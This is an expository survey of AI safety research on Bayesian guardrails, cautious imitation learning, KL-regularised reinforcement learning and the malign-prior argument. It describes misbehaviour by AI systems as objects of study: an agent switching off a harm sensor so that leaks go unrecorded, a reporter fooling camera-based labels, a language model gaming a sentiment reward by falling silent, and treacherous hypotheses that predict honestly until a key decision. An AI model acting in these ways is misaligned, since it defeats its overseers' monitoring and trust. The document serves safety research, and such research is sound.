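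If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the truth throughout the run. The proof of this theorem uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never falls below δw. When this holds, the truth's posterior is always greater than α. A running total of posteriors is at most 1, so α times the running total is at most α, and the truth always has enough weight to qualify.

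The harm bound follows because, if the truth is in the set, the highest estimate in the set cannot be lower than the truth's. The guarantee covers all times and all proposed actions together, so if the guardrail has the exact posterior, an adversary gains nothing by searching for an action whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

### What it costs to include the truth

With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with one part in 20,000 of the total weight can then block an action by itself.

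That is less paralysing than it sounds if the data can refute the alarming theories. In the inspector's problem, suppose the true fault rate is 30% and the inspector initially considers a rival rate of 50% equally likely. It then takes about 121 tests to reduce the rival's probability to 1 in 20,480.

Theories that the data cannot refute can stay above the cut-off indefinitely. Suppose the truth takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For δ = 0.05, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³². The inspector's rival would still drop out after about 880 tests. But a theory could match the truth in every respect except that one action, which nobody has ever tried, causes a catastrophe. If the exception takes 50 bits to describe, this theory starts out about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the truth. Those odds don't change until somebody tries the action, so once the truth has most of the posterior,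 the theory is still far above the cut-off. The guardrail therefore blocks the action, which prevents anyone from gathering evidence that it is safe. The same happens for exceptions of up to about 104 bits, which is enough to single out a great many untried actions.

If the true theory has a tiny prior, the guardrail must therefore forbid almost anything new. This is a drawback of using a hypothesis class broad enough to make realizability plausible. The designer also has to guess w, since she doesn't know which theory is true. If she guesses too high and sets α accordingly, the guarantee no longer holds, and she gets no warning from the guardrail.

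While the sensors work, a small enough α at least keeps both the theory about actual harm and the rival theory about recorded harm in the set.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options, or arms. Each arm has a known list of ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each actual reward adds normal noise with variance 1. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so the agent can calculate its posterior exactly, and the true list is always among those it considers.

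If a reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. E is roughly the expected average reward of the best arm, so the arms that earn the agent the most reward are also the most dangerous. This imitates cases where a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals E causes an explosion half the time, and pulling one whose average is 1.28 lower causes an explosion 10% of the time.

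Episodes last up to 25 steps, and the agent favours arms with higher expected reward without always picking the best. Before each choice, a guardrail removes the arms whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a limit C. If it removes them all, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true probability | Almost no deaths when C is small, but many at C = 10% |
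| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories | No deaths when C is small; frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail when C is larger |
| Independent-data bound | The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, though the data break its assumptions |
| Leading theories | The highest estimate in the set | Depends strongly on α |

The deaths under the cheating guardrail show that limiting the risk of each action is a poor way to limit total risk. If every arm the agent pulled had a 10% chance of exploding, about 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion, even if the harm estimate were perfect.

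With α close to 0, the guardrail that uses the leading theories rejects almost every arm, which prevents deaths but leaves the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom rejects an arm and the agent often dies. Taking more risk raises the reward up to a point, but at C = 10% the reward lost to early deaths eventually exceeds the reward gained from the risks. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performs much like the posterior predictive, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage of a moderate α over ordinary Bayesian averaging. The advantage of the leading set is its guarantee, which holds only when α is very small.

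A further test measured how often the leading theories' highest estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but it gives no guarantee when α is above 0.001. The observed frequency at larger α was well above the guaranteed minimum. But among actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the highest estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least. Because the measure counts all actions equally, it can be high even when the most dangerous risks are underestimated.

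### Conjectures and open problems

Six months before the theorems appeared, Bengio set out the idea behind them as a research programme in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argued that an AI that kept track of every plausible hypothesis could act safely by rejecting any action expected to cause major harm under at least one of them. The essay assumes that the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, since it best explains the data. But unlucky data can lower the true hypothesis's posterior, so the later theorems require "plausible" to include hypotheses with a posterior as low as δ times the truth's prior.

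The essay's proposed test searches for a hypothesis whose joint probability with harm exceeds a threshold. This joint probability is the hypothesis's posterior times the probability of harm under it. The same product appears in the weak bound, so the bound shows how low the threshold must be. For 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, a search meant to keep the true risk below 1% must look for products as small as one in two million.

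Bengio also hoped that the safety bounds would converge to an exact upper limit on risk as computing power grew. The 2024 theorems do not establish this, because they assume the exact posterior. According to the essay, if a network that approximates the posterior includes a false hypothesis, the guardrail only becomes more cautious, and further training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. The serious danger is a "missing mode", a highly probable hypothesis to which the network gives almost no weight. Sampling hypotheses from the network will not reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces the missing one.

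He suggests two remedies, neither of them proven. One is to search for hypotheses with a second, more exploratory model. The other is to have the network learn the theories in the scientific literature. A published theory can be described briefly by referring to it, so a prior that favours short descriptions would favour it. If this worked, the network would miss only theories that people had missed too.

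The 2024 paper leaves six problems open. One is approximation error. An agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in a neural network's risk estimates, and the guarantee would then fail because it assumes exact estimates. Two others are estimating the posterior efficiently and searching for a cautious theory at the moment of decision. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the leading set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also want bounds for theories that explain only part of the data, since a complete theory of the world is too large to handle, and a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

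The remaining problem is excessive caution. However much data the system has, some simple theory may still wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm, and no theorem limits how much this hampers the agent. The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work on pessimism. The 2026 Scientist AI argument addresses several of these problems differently.

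### Imitating a human cautiously

A system that copies a trusted person needs to know what that person would do, but it does not need to predict harm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the leading set to this task. Earlier theory had assumed that the learner could restart its environment after a mistake. Their setting allows no restarts, and both the environment and the person's behaviour may depend on the entire past.

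The imitator's hypotheses are possible policies for the person, whom the paper calls the demonstrator. The imitator updates the policies' weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it forms the leading set by the same rule as before and gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

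| Action | Policy A | Policy B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Stop | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | 20% |

If the set contains the demonstrator's true policy, the imitator never chooses an action on its own initiative with higher probability than the demonstrator would. In the example, if A is true, the demonstrator never stops, so neither does the imitator.

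The overall chance of an action can still rise a little, because the demonstrator also acts when asked. If A is true, the total chance of going right is 30% plus 20% × 30%, or 36%. An action's total probability is at most (1 + the probability of asking) times its probability under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over time, and a factor of 1.2 at each of a hundred steps gives about 80 million. A proof that rare disasters stay rare therefore has to show that the imitator asks less and less often.

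Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Let θ be the probability of asking at each step, w the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking goes to zero, but the total number of questions may still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. The true policy always stays in the leading set with probability at least 1 − α/w.

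A simulation shows how the method can behave in a small world. The demonstrator, who works for a travel agency, recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, and each client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching his tastes. The imitator considers 3¹², or about half a million, possible policies and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator made roughly 96% of the recommendations without help.

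The theorem is far weaker than this result. If all the policies start with equal weight, its limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The limit is so large because the bound divides by α³, and α must be well below w. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest that in practice the learner could begin by watching the demonstrator for a while. If the policies differ clearly during that period, the true one gains weight quickly, and its posterior can then serve as a much larger w.

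The paper's main safety result concerns a bad event B within the first t steps. Write p for the probability of B if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and s for the limit on the sum of θ³. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the leading set is at most

t²s / ( ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3))) )³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but only as fast as a negative power of the logarithm of 1/p. For the travel agency, the bound falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). No ordinary accident is that improbable, so the bound gives no useful protection against an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs. But if the demonstrator would never cause an event (p = 0), the imitator will not cause it either, unless the true policy drops out of the leading set. For the travel agency, the chance of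 that is at most one in 190 million.

Even this result holds only under two conditions. First, the class must contain the demonstrator's exact policy. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many settings, since a computational model of a person will never match the person perfectly. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but they do not prove it. Second, the environment must be "fair", meaning that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. Customers who reacted differently to a machine than to a person using the same words would break this condition.

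An imitator is also unlikely to do much better than the person it copies. This is why Cohen and Hutter preferred a pessimistic planner. They expected it to outperform some mentors by a wide margin, but they argued for this only informally.

### Optimising near an imitator

A common way to go beyond imitation is to train a model to predict what people do, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while limiting how far it departs from the original model. Developers usually measure this departure by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that every leading language model at the time was trained this way. The reward never quite matches what the designers want, and the limit is meant to stop the system from exploiting the difference.

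The limit on KL divergence works well if the original model is the trusted person, because any policy that might take an action the person never would then has an infinite divergence. But a Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to actions it cannot yet rule out. If it gives a 1% chance to an action the person would never take, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator, though its divergence from the person is infinite.

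Cohen and colleagues prove that this weakness is severe for an imitator based on Solomonoff's mixture. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time the system sends an email to a certain office. For every policy in the mixture, there is a variant that behaves identically until E and then pursues nearly maximal reward. The variant's program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe E, the reward, a target amount of reward and a search for a policy that reaches the target. Its prior is therefore lower by a factor of at most about 2^Δ. Until E happens, the variant and the original make the same predictions, so the data cannot change the odds between them.

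When E occurs, roughly 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight is on the variants. A system that switches to maximising reward at that moment incurs a one-time penalty of about Δ bits, then follows behaviour that is possible under the imitator's model. If Δ is 100, the penalty is about 69 nats. Averaged over a million actions, that is 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like near-perfect fidelity.

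More training data barely helps, because the imitator learns what people do after familiar events, while the argument requires only one simple event that has not happened yet. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The same kind of slow growth delays Solomonoff's predictor on a constant sequence. Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse, because the only actions that become more probable would be those that maximise the reward, even when the original model is a perfect copy of the person.

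To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. They limited the trained policy to a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

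The teacher learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply gets a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty turns used most of the budget. After that, the original model assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none. The teacher switched to silence reliably with a budget of 20 and some of the time with a budget of 10. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above that of the budget-10 policy in about 85% of cases and above that of the budget-20 policy in about 89%.

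A budget of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain even if the model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 per conversation. The researchers doubt that a teacher kept responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even 1 in 22,000 of the model's training conversations. If they are right, the trained policy was further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as the theory predicts. In longer conversations, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one, which suggests that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

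The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that a policy can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty, but not that seeking maximal reward is simple enough for a real network to give it noticeable weight. Mixtral also doesn't perform exact Bayesian inference or come close to Solomonoff's mixture.

The proposed remedy is to measure the KL divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the leading set contains the true policy, this imitator gives every action a probability no higher than the person would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person, and a policy that might take an action the person never would again has infinite divergence. Sometimes no policy meets the limit, and the system has to stop and ask for help. Nobody knows how to run the method at scale. Cohen and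 colleagues consider replacing the leading set with several networks, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important hypothesis.

### Is plain imitation safe?

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation with no added reward would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards being a good one.

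This is compatible with their result on reinforcement learning. Suppose an imitator gives a disastrous action a probability of one in 22,000. A system that samples from the imitator takes the action about once in 22,000 opportunities, while a system that optimises with a KL budget of 10 can search for the action and take it every time. Sampling can still do harm at that rate if opportunities are frequent, so the defence depends on the imitator's errors being extremely rare or mostly harmless.

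Most of the paper answers six arguments that imitation is dangerous. In several of them, a good imitator would contain a planning process that might seize control for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a model of what its actions do. The internal steps of a prediction have never had visible effects outside the computer before the prediction was finished, so in the simplest adequate model they affect only the calculation. They add that a plan inside the imitator is only a set of values in memory, so if the imitator works out how a person would order computer parts, no parts are ordered unless something sends the emails.

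Another argument is that perfect goal-seeking may be simpler to describe than human goal-seeking, so a learner that prefers short descriptions might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour in the data is easy to tell apart from a strategy of taking over the world to be sure of success. A learner that switched to perfect goal-seeking in only a few special contexts would need a long description of the exceptions. But by their own theorem about novel events, a Solomonoff imitator still gives some weight to such exceptions, however long their description. That weight may be tiny, which is safe enough if the imitator only samples but not if somebody optimises it.

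Cohen and Hutter also consider a system that comes to believe it is writing the story of a superintelligence. A human author can write that the character conquers the world, but doesn't know how to do that, so a faithful imitation of the author would not contain a working plan. The remaining two arguments concern hypotheses or networks that imitate well until stopping becomes advantageous, and Cohen and Hutter regard both as implausible.

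The defence is informal, and its opening premise is weaker than it looks. The data cover what people have done with human abilities, and no one has ever had the option of total control, so they hardly show what people would do with it. An imitator that runs in thousands of copies, or much faster than a person, could have options that no demonstrator had. The cautious imitator would ask for help in such a situation if its leading policies disagreed, but an ordinary trained network has no such rule and produces its best guess.

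## Hypotheses that fit the data but differ later

The odds between two hypotheses stay at their prior value as long as both assign the same probability to everything the learner sees. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. It is harmless if the hypotheses also agree on every question anybody will ask, but if they disagree about something the learner has not observed, or cannot observe, the learner's answer depends on the prior.

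### Actual harm and recorded harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose a chemical plant trains a guardrail on its daily log of gas leaks. Under the leak hypothesis, "harm" in the data means that gas leaked, while under the log hypothesis it means that the log shows a leak. Let their prior weights be 1% and 99%. As long as the sensor works, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the weights are unchanged after 10,000 days.

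An AI system that runs the plant now proposes to switch off the sensor and vent a tank. The leak hypothesis predicts a 90% chance of harm from this, while the log hypothesis predicts none, because a sensor that is off records nothing. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.9%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the action. More data of the same kind would not change that probability. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent could try to reach the unusual states in which harm occurs but goes unrecorded.

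Their guardrail based on the leading theories does better here. With α at 0.0001, a hypothesis with a weight of 1% belongs to the leading set, so the estimate is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action. While the sensor works, the leak hypothesis keeps a fixed share of the log hypothesis's weight, so the lower bound on the true process's posterior also keeps the leak hypothesis's posterior at or above δ times its prior. For δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0005 to guarantee that the leak hypothesis stays in the leading set.

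The protection ends the first time the records are wrong. For example, gas might leak on a day when the sensor is broken, so that the log shows no leak. If the leak hypothesis gave that entry a probability of 0.1%, because other instruments pointed to a leak, and the log hypothesis gave it 100%, the weight of the leak hypothesis falls from 1% to about 0.001%, and it drops out of the leading set. The log hypothesis gains weight because it correctly describes how the data arise, even though its meaning of "harm" is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the leak hypothesis also counts tampering with the records as harm, a system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering. That would not help when a sensor breaks by accident.

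### The preferences behind behaviour

An assistant that infers what people want from what they do has a similar problem. A person's behaviour depends on both her preferences and how she turns them into choices. Suppose a woman takes the stairs every morning. She may like stairs and choose well, or hate them and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and follow a habit. Each explanation predicts that she will take the stairs tomorrow.

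Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that using a simplicity prior, which favours simpler explanations, doesn't solve the problem. Adding a few bits to a complete description of what the woman does in every situation turns it into an explanation in which she chooses perfectly and wants only to do exactly those things. Any other explanation must also determine what she does, so it can be shorter than this artificial one by at most a constant. A realistic explanation, which separates her wishes from her mistakes, contains more information and may well be longer.

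Reversing both her preferences and her way of choosing also takes only a few bits. If it takes ten, the prior favours the original explanation over the reversed one by about 1,000 to 1, and no observation of her behaviour can improve those odds.

An assistant that only copies the woman will take the stairs whichever explanation it adopts, but one that acts on the preferences it has inferred could do the opposite of what she wants in a new situation, with regret close to the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values, because these assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone.

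### Answers that people cannot check

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described a related problem that it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second component, the reporter, on cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter translates the system's internal model of the vault into an answer. Another answers with whatever a person watching the camera would believe.

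The translating reporter and the reporter that predicts people's beliefs agree whenever those beliefs are correct. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is safe. Training cases with correct labels cannot distinguish the two. As with the plant's log, the labels are a record of what people believed, so incorrect labels favour the second reporter. If people mislabel ten cases, and each mistake is 100 times as likely under the second reporter, the odds in its favour increase by a factor of 10²⁰.

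The Center's researchers considered many training methods and described how each might fail. The safety argument for the Scientist AI includes its own reply.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Unlike the cases so far, the malign-prior argument concerns hypotheses about worlds whose inhabitants choose when the predictions diverge from those of rival hypotheses. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the argument in 2016, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets it out in detail. It is about Solomonoff's mixture, which ignores how long a program runs.

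Its first premise is that the shortest program for a task may work in a strange way. Xu imagines a version of the Python programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters then takes 10,000. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program, so the programmer can type only "exec" in the long form and put the rest in quotation marks, for a total of about 1,040 letters. Nearly every short program in this language would use "exec", and any safety features of the new language would not apply to the quoted code.

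A program that predicts what someone will type might simulate her room, the Earth or the universe. Simulating the universe could take the least code, because its initial conditions may be simpler than the Earth's. But the program also needs a rule, often called a bridge rule, for finding her typing within the simulation, and Xu expects this rule to be very complicated. An even shorter program might simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate ours and output what she types.

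The argument therefore also requires that some very short programs produce intelligent life. Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to estimate how short such programs could be. The rules take about 6 bytes, a starting pattern might take 8, and a rule for reading certain cells as output might take 2. Xu widens the total of 16 bytes to a range of 10 to 1,000. He estimates that specifying that someone is using a particular version of the prior to make an important decision would take at least a megabyte, so a world with reasoners in it adds very little to the length of a successful program.

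The next premise is that these reasoners could influence the predictor and would want to. If they found that their own universe had simple laws, they could infer that programs containing them have some weight in the universal prior. They could then arrange the parts of their world that a simple output rule would read. They would have a motive to do so wherever people act on the predictor's output. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where people use a predictor to learn what someone who thinks for a year in a sealed room will produce.

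Finally, the reasoners' program must predict at least as well as an honest hypothesis, given its length. Xu argues that the reasoners can concentrate on the situations that matter to them. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that about one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring the rest, they gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to about 30 to 40 bits of program length. An honest program has to use those bits to specify where its data come from.

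If all this is right, the predictor could put much of its weight on programs whose inhabitants predict accurately until an important question arrives, and then give the answer that serves their interests.

### Why Solomonoff's bound does not rule this out

Solomonoff's bound does not limit when errors occur, so it allows a failure of this kind. Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 bits and the malign one 970. They make the same predictions until the chosen moment, so the malign program stays favored by about a billion to one. Then the learner faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new program is safe to run. The correct answer is no, but the malign program gives that answer a probability of practically zero, so the learner gives it about one in a billion.

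This mistake adds 30 ln 2, or about 20.8, to the total KL error. The bound for a truth of 1,000 bits is 693, which allows 33 mistakes of this size. All 33 could happen if the prior contained 33 groups of malign programs, each outweighing the honest program and all the later groups together by a billion to one. Each group loses its influence once it has misled the learner and the learner sees the correct answer, but by then people may have run the unsafe program.

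More training data solves this problem only where designers can train on every kind of question that the reasoners might single out, or can recover from a mistake and learn from it. In the long run, reasoners who distort predictions lose weight to the truth, but training the predictor on a great deal of data before asking it anything important removes only the hypotheses that err during training. Reasoners who can recognise an important question can predict honestly until it arrives, and if nobody can check the answer in time, they lose no weight before the damage occurs.

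### Other objections and replies

A program that predicts well at first and badly later seems to need extra code for the switch, which would make it longer than the honest program. Xu replies that the reasoners inside the program decide to mislead the learner, so the switch need not be written into the program, just as people's plans are not written into the laws of physics. This answers the claim that a malign program must be longer, but it does not show that one is shorter.

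Another objection is that groups with opposing aims would cancel out. Xu answers that the penalty on length is exponential, so the simplest group might outweigh all the others. If 100 groups had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability and still expect a hundredth of the gains.

Critics also doubt that the reasoners could know which parts of their world the program outputs. If the program has 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings that leave no trace inside the simulated world, the reasoners face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence does not help them guess. Defenders reply that the reasoners could send their predictions through many channels at once, and that an honest program also needs a rule for reading its output from one particular camera. The outcome depends on which rule is shorter, and nobody has calculated this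 for a realistic case.

A designer might try to change the prior. The speed prior gives less weight to programs that run for a long time, including any that must simulate a civilisation's history before predicting anything. But Xu reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search briefly and accept a somewhat slow solution, which could use the extra time for malign reasoning. Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, using precise historical details that outsiders would need a lot of computation to simulate. This would remove the advantage of specialising in one version of the prior, provided that no civilisation could simulate the details with little computation and that different civilisations could not coordinate.

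Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so Xu allows that the problem might not matter in practice. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review published with Xu's essay. She thinks the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful system that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Such a hypothesis has to explain why the system receives these particular inputs, and the hypothesis that somebody is simulating the system might do this in fewer bits than a correct bridge rule. Kosoy expects a robust defence to require hypotheses that describe the world without reference to the system's viewpoint.

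Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also presents an argument that doesn't rely on Solomonoff's mixture. He considers an oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions during a conflict with an alien civilisation. If the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence the decision, its best prediction is whatever the simulator will show it next. This version of the argument assumes nothing about program length, but it requires the oracle to find the simulation more likely than the ordinary world.

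Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives Christiano's original argument more credit than he once did. Solomonoff's predictor does not favor the hypothesis that it is running on a computer, even though any predictor of our universe must be inside that universe. Wyeth thinks this mistake might make the predictor vulnerable to attack, but he still has many reservations. His essay is the newest of the ten posts listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026.

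The malign-prior argument does not show that such an attack is likely, because its estimates of program length are guesses and could easily be wrong by more than the 30 or 40 bits at stake. Even some of the argument's defenders doubt that the attack will matter much in realistic systems. A machine that finds and runs hypotheses far more intelligent than itself uses its computing power badly, and designers have other reasons to avoid building one.

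### Can asking for help solve the problem?

An imitator that asks its demonstrator for help whenever its leading policies disagree seems well protected against such hypotheses. Michael Cohen presented the imitation theorem this way in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is the risk that a learning process selects a model with aims of its own. Demski described most earlier work on it as informal or semi-formal in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), so a theorem was welcome. The discussion under Cohen's post was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask.

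In a hard case from Christiano, an imitator has a million equally likely hypotheses about a person who always acts predictably, and only one is correct. It faces a million decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, every false hypothesis predicts the same disastrous action, and only the true hypothesis differs. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis is wrong and the rest are right. Because one hypothesis always differs from the rest and the imitator can't tell whether it is the true one, it has to ask the person every time.

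The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to one over the prior weight of the truth. For a detailed model of a human, Christiano thought this weight was probably below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion. Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and that his own theorem gives a worse limit.

Cohen replied that evidence rules out many real hypotheses at once. Most false models of a person go wrong almost immediately, and he guessed that one paragraph of text would refute at least half of those with more prior weight than the truth. As long as this continues, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of one over the truth's weight. The false hypotheses that remain can predict correctly and err only deliberately. The important quantity is then the weight of these treacherous hypotheses relative to the truth.

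Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least w and that all malign hypotheses together have at most m. Every hypothesis makes definite predictions of 0 or 1, and the learner discards any with a weight below w. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than m, the learner predicts the value with the larger total, because removing every malign hypothesis could not reverse the result. It also makes a prediction if all the survivors agree, and otherwise asks for the correct answer.

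At first, each question removes about half of the surviving weight, since the totals were nearly equal. Once the surviving weight is close to m, each question removes at least one hypothesis, and only about m/w of them can be left. The number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/m) + m/w.

If the malign hypotheses have a total weight m of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the truth has a weight w of 2⁻⁶⁰, this is about 50 + 1,024. If the malign hypotheses outweigh the truth by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, it is about 10³⁰. The second term stays near 1,000 or below only if the truth has at least a thousandth of the malign hypotheses' total weight.

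Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for people who act predictably. For people whose choices involve chance, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of m/w, because a malign hypothesis could shift the probabilities only slightly. Keeping that number near 1,000 would then require the true hypothesis to have about a thirtieth of the malign weight. The sketch also assumes that answers supported by benign hypotheses are safe and that asking never does harm. Christiano worried about the second assumption because many AI systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

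The participants disagreed most about the size of m/w. Cohen's best guess was that treacherous models are longer than honest ones, because a treacherous model has to work out both the truth and when to depart from it, and the part that works out the truth should be shorter on its own. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate and run a much longer one, just as simple physical laws can give rise to a person. He added that if complete models take a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the honest one took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That difference of one part in ten billion would make the number of questions unworkably large.

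Cohen thought many treacherous models would choose the same important moments to err, so one question would expose many of them. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid any moment at which the imitator was likely to ask. If there were a billion such models and people were willing to answer only a billion questions, he expected at least one to succeed at an opportunity about as good as the billionth best. Hubinger suggested that the models might instead behave correctly until the true model had dropped out of the leading set and then all err together. Cohen answered that his theorem shows a small enough α prevents this, although the imitator may then ask questions for much longer.

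Hubinger at first objected that the theorem avoided the problem by assuming that the trained model is a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can still select a model with its own aims. Hubinger withdrew the objection but maintained that most of the danger comes from differences between Bayesian updating and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

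## How close trained neural networks come to Bayesian inference

Theorems about the exact posterior apply to a neural network only to the extent that its outputs match that posterior. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the match, mostly in small problems where they can calculate the posterior exactly.

### Why training on many tasks leads to the posterior predictive

Suppose a programmer draws one of the inspector's three fault rates from her prior, generates a run of components at that rate, and repeats this millions of times. He then trains a network with log loss to predict each component from the earlier ones in its run, without showing it the rate. About 38.5% of the runs that begin faulty, sound, faulty continue with a faulty component, so a forecast of 38.5% has the lowest average log loss after that beginning. This is also the inspector's posterior predictive probability.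 The same holds for every other beginning, so a network with the lowest possible loss would reproduce all her forecasts without doing her calculation.

In general, if ξ is the Bayesian mixture over the training tasks and ρ is the network's distribution over sequences, then

expected log loss of ρ = expected log loss of ξ + KL divergence of ρ from ξ.

The last term is zero only when the two distributions agree. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) use this argument to show that a network trained on the outputs of random programs could in principle approach Solomonoff's predictor. The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right weights, and they call both assumptions unrealistic. It also needs unlimited data, because the network has few or no examples of what follows a beginning that seldom or never occurs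 in training.

Errors after rare beginnings also have little effect on the average loss. About 4.8% of runs begin faulty, sound, faulty. A network that then outputs 30% instead of the correct 38.5% raises the average loss by about 0.0008. Only one run in 5,000 begins with ten faulty components, after which the correct forecast is almost 50%. A network that outputs 10% in that case makes a much larger error but raises the average loss by only 0.0001.

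Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much harm a small average gap can hide. Let η be the KL divergence of the network from the mixture over a whole sequence, measured in bits, and let w be the prior weight of the task that the network actually faces. They prove that

total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

If w is one in a million, the total squared error is at most about 13.8 for the exact mixture and about 1,120 for a network with η = 0.001.

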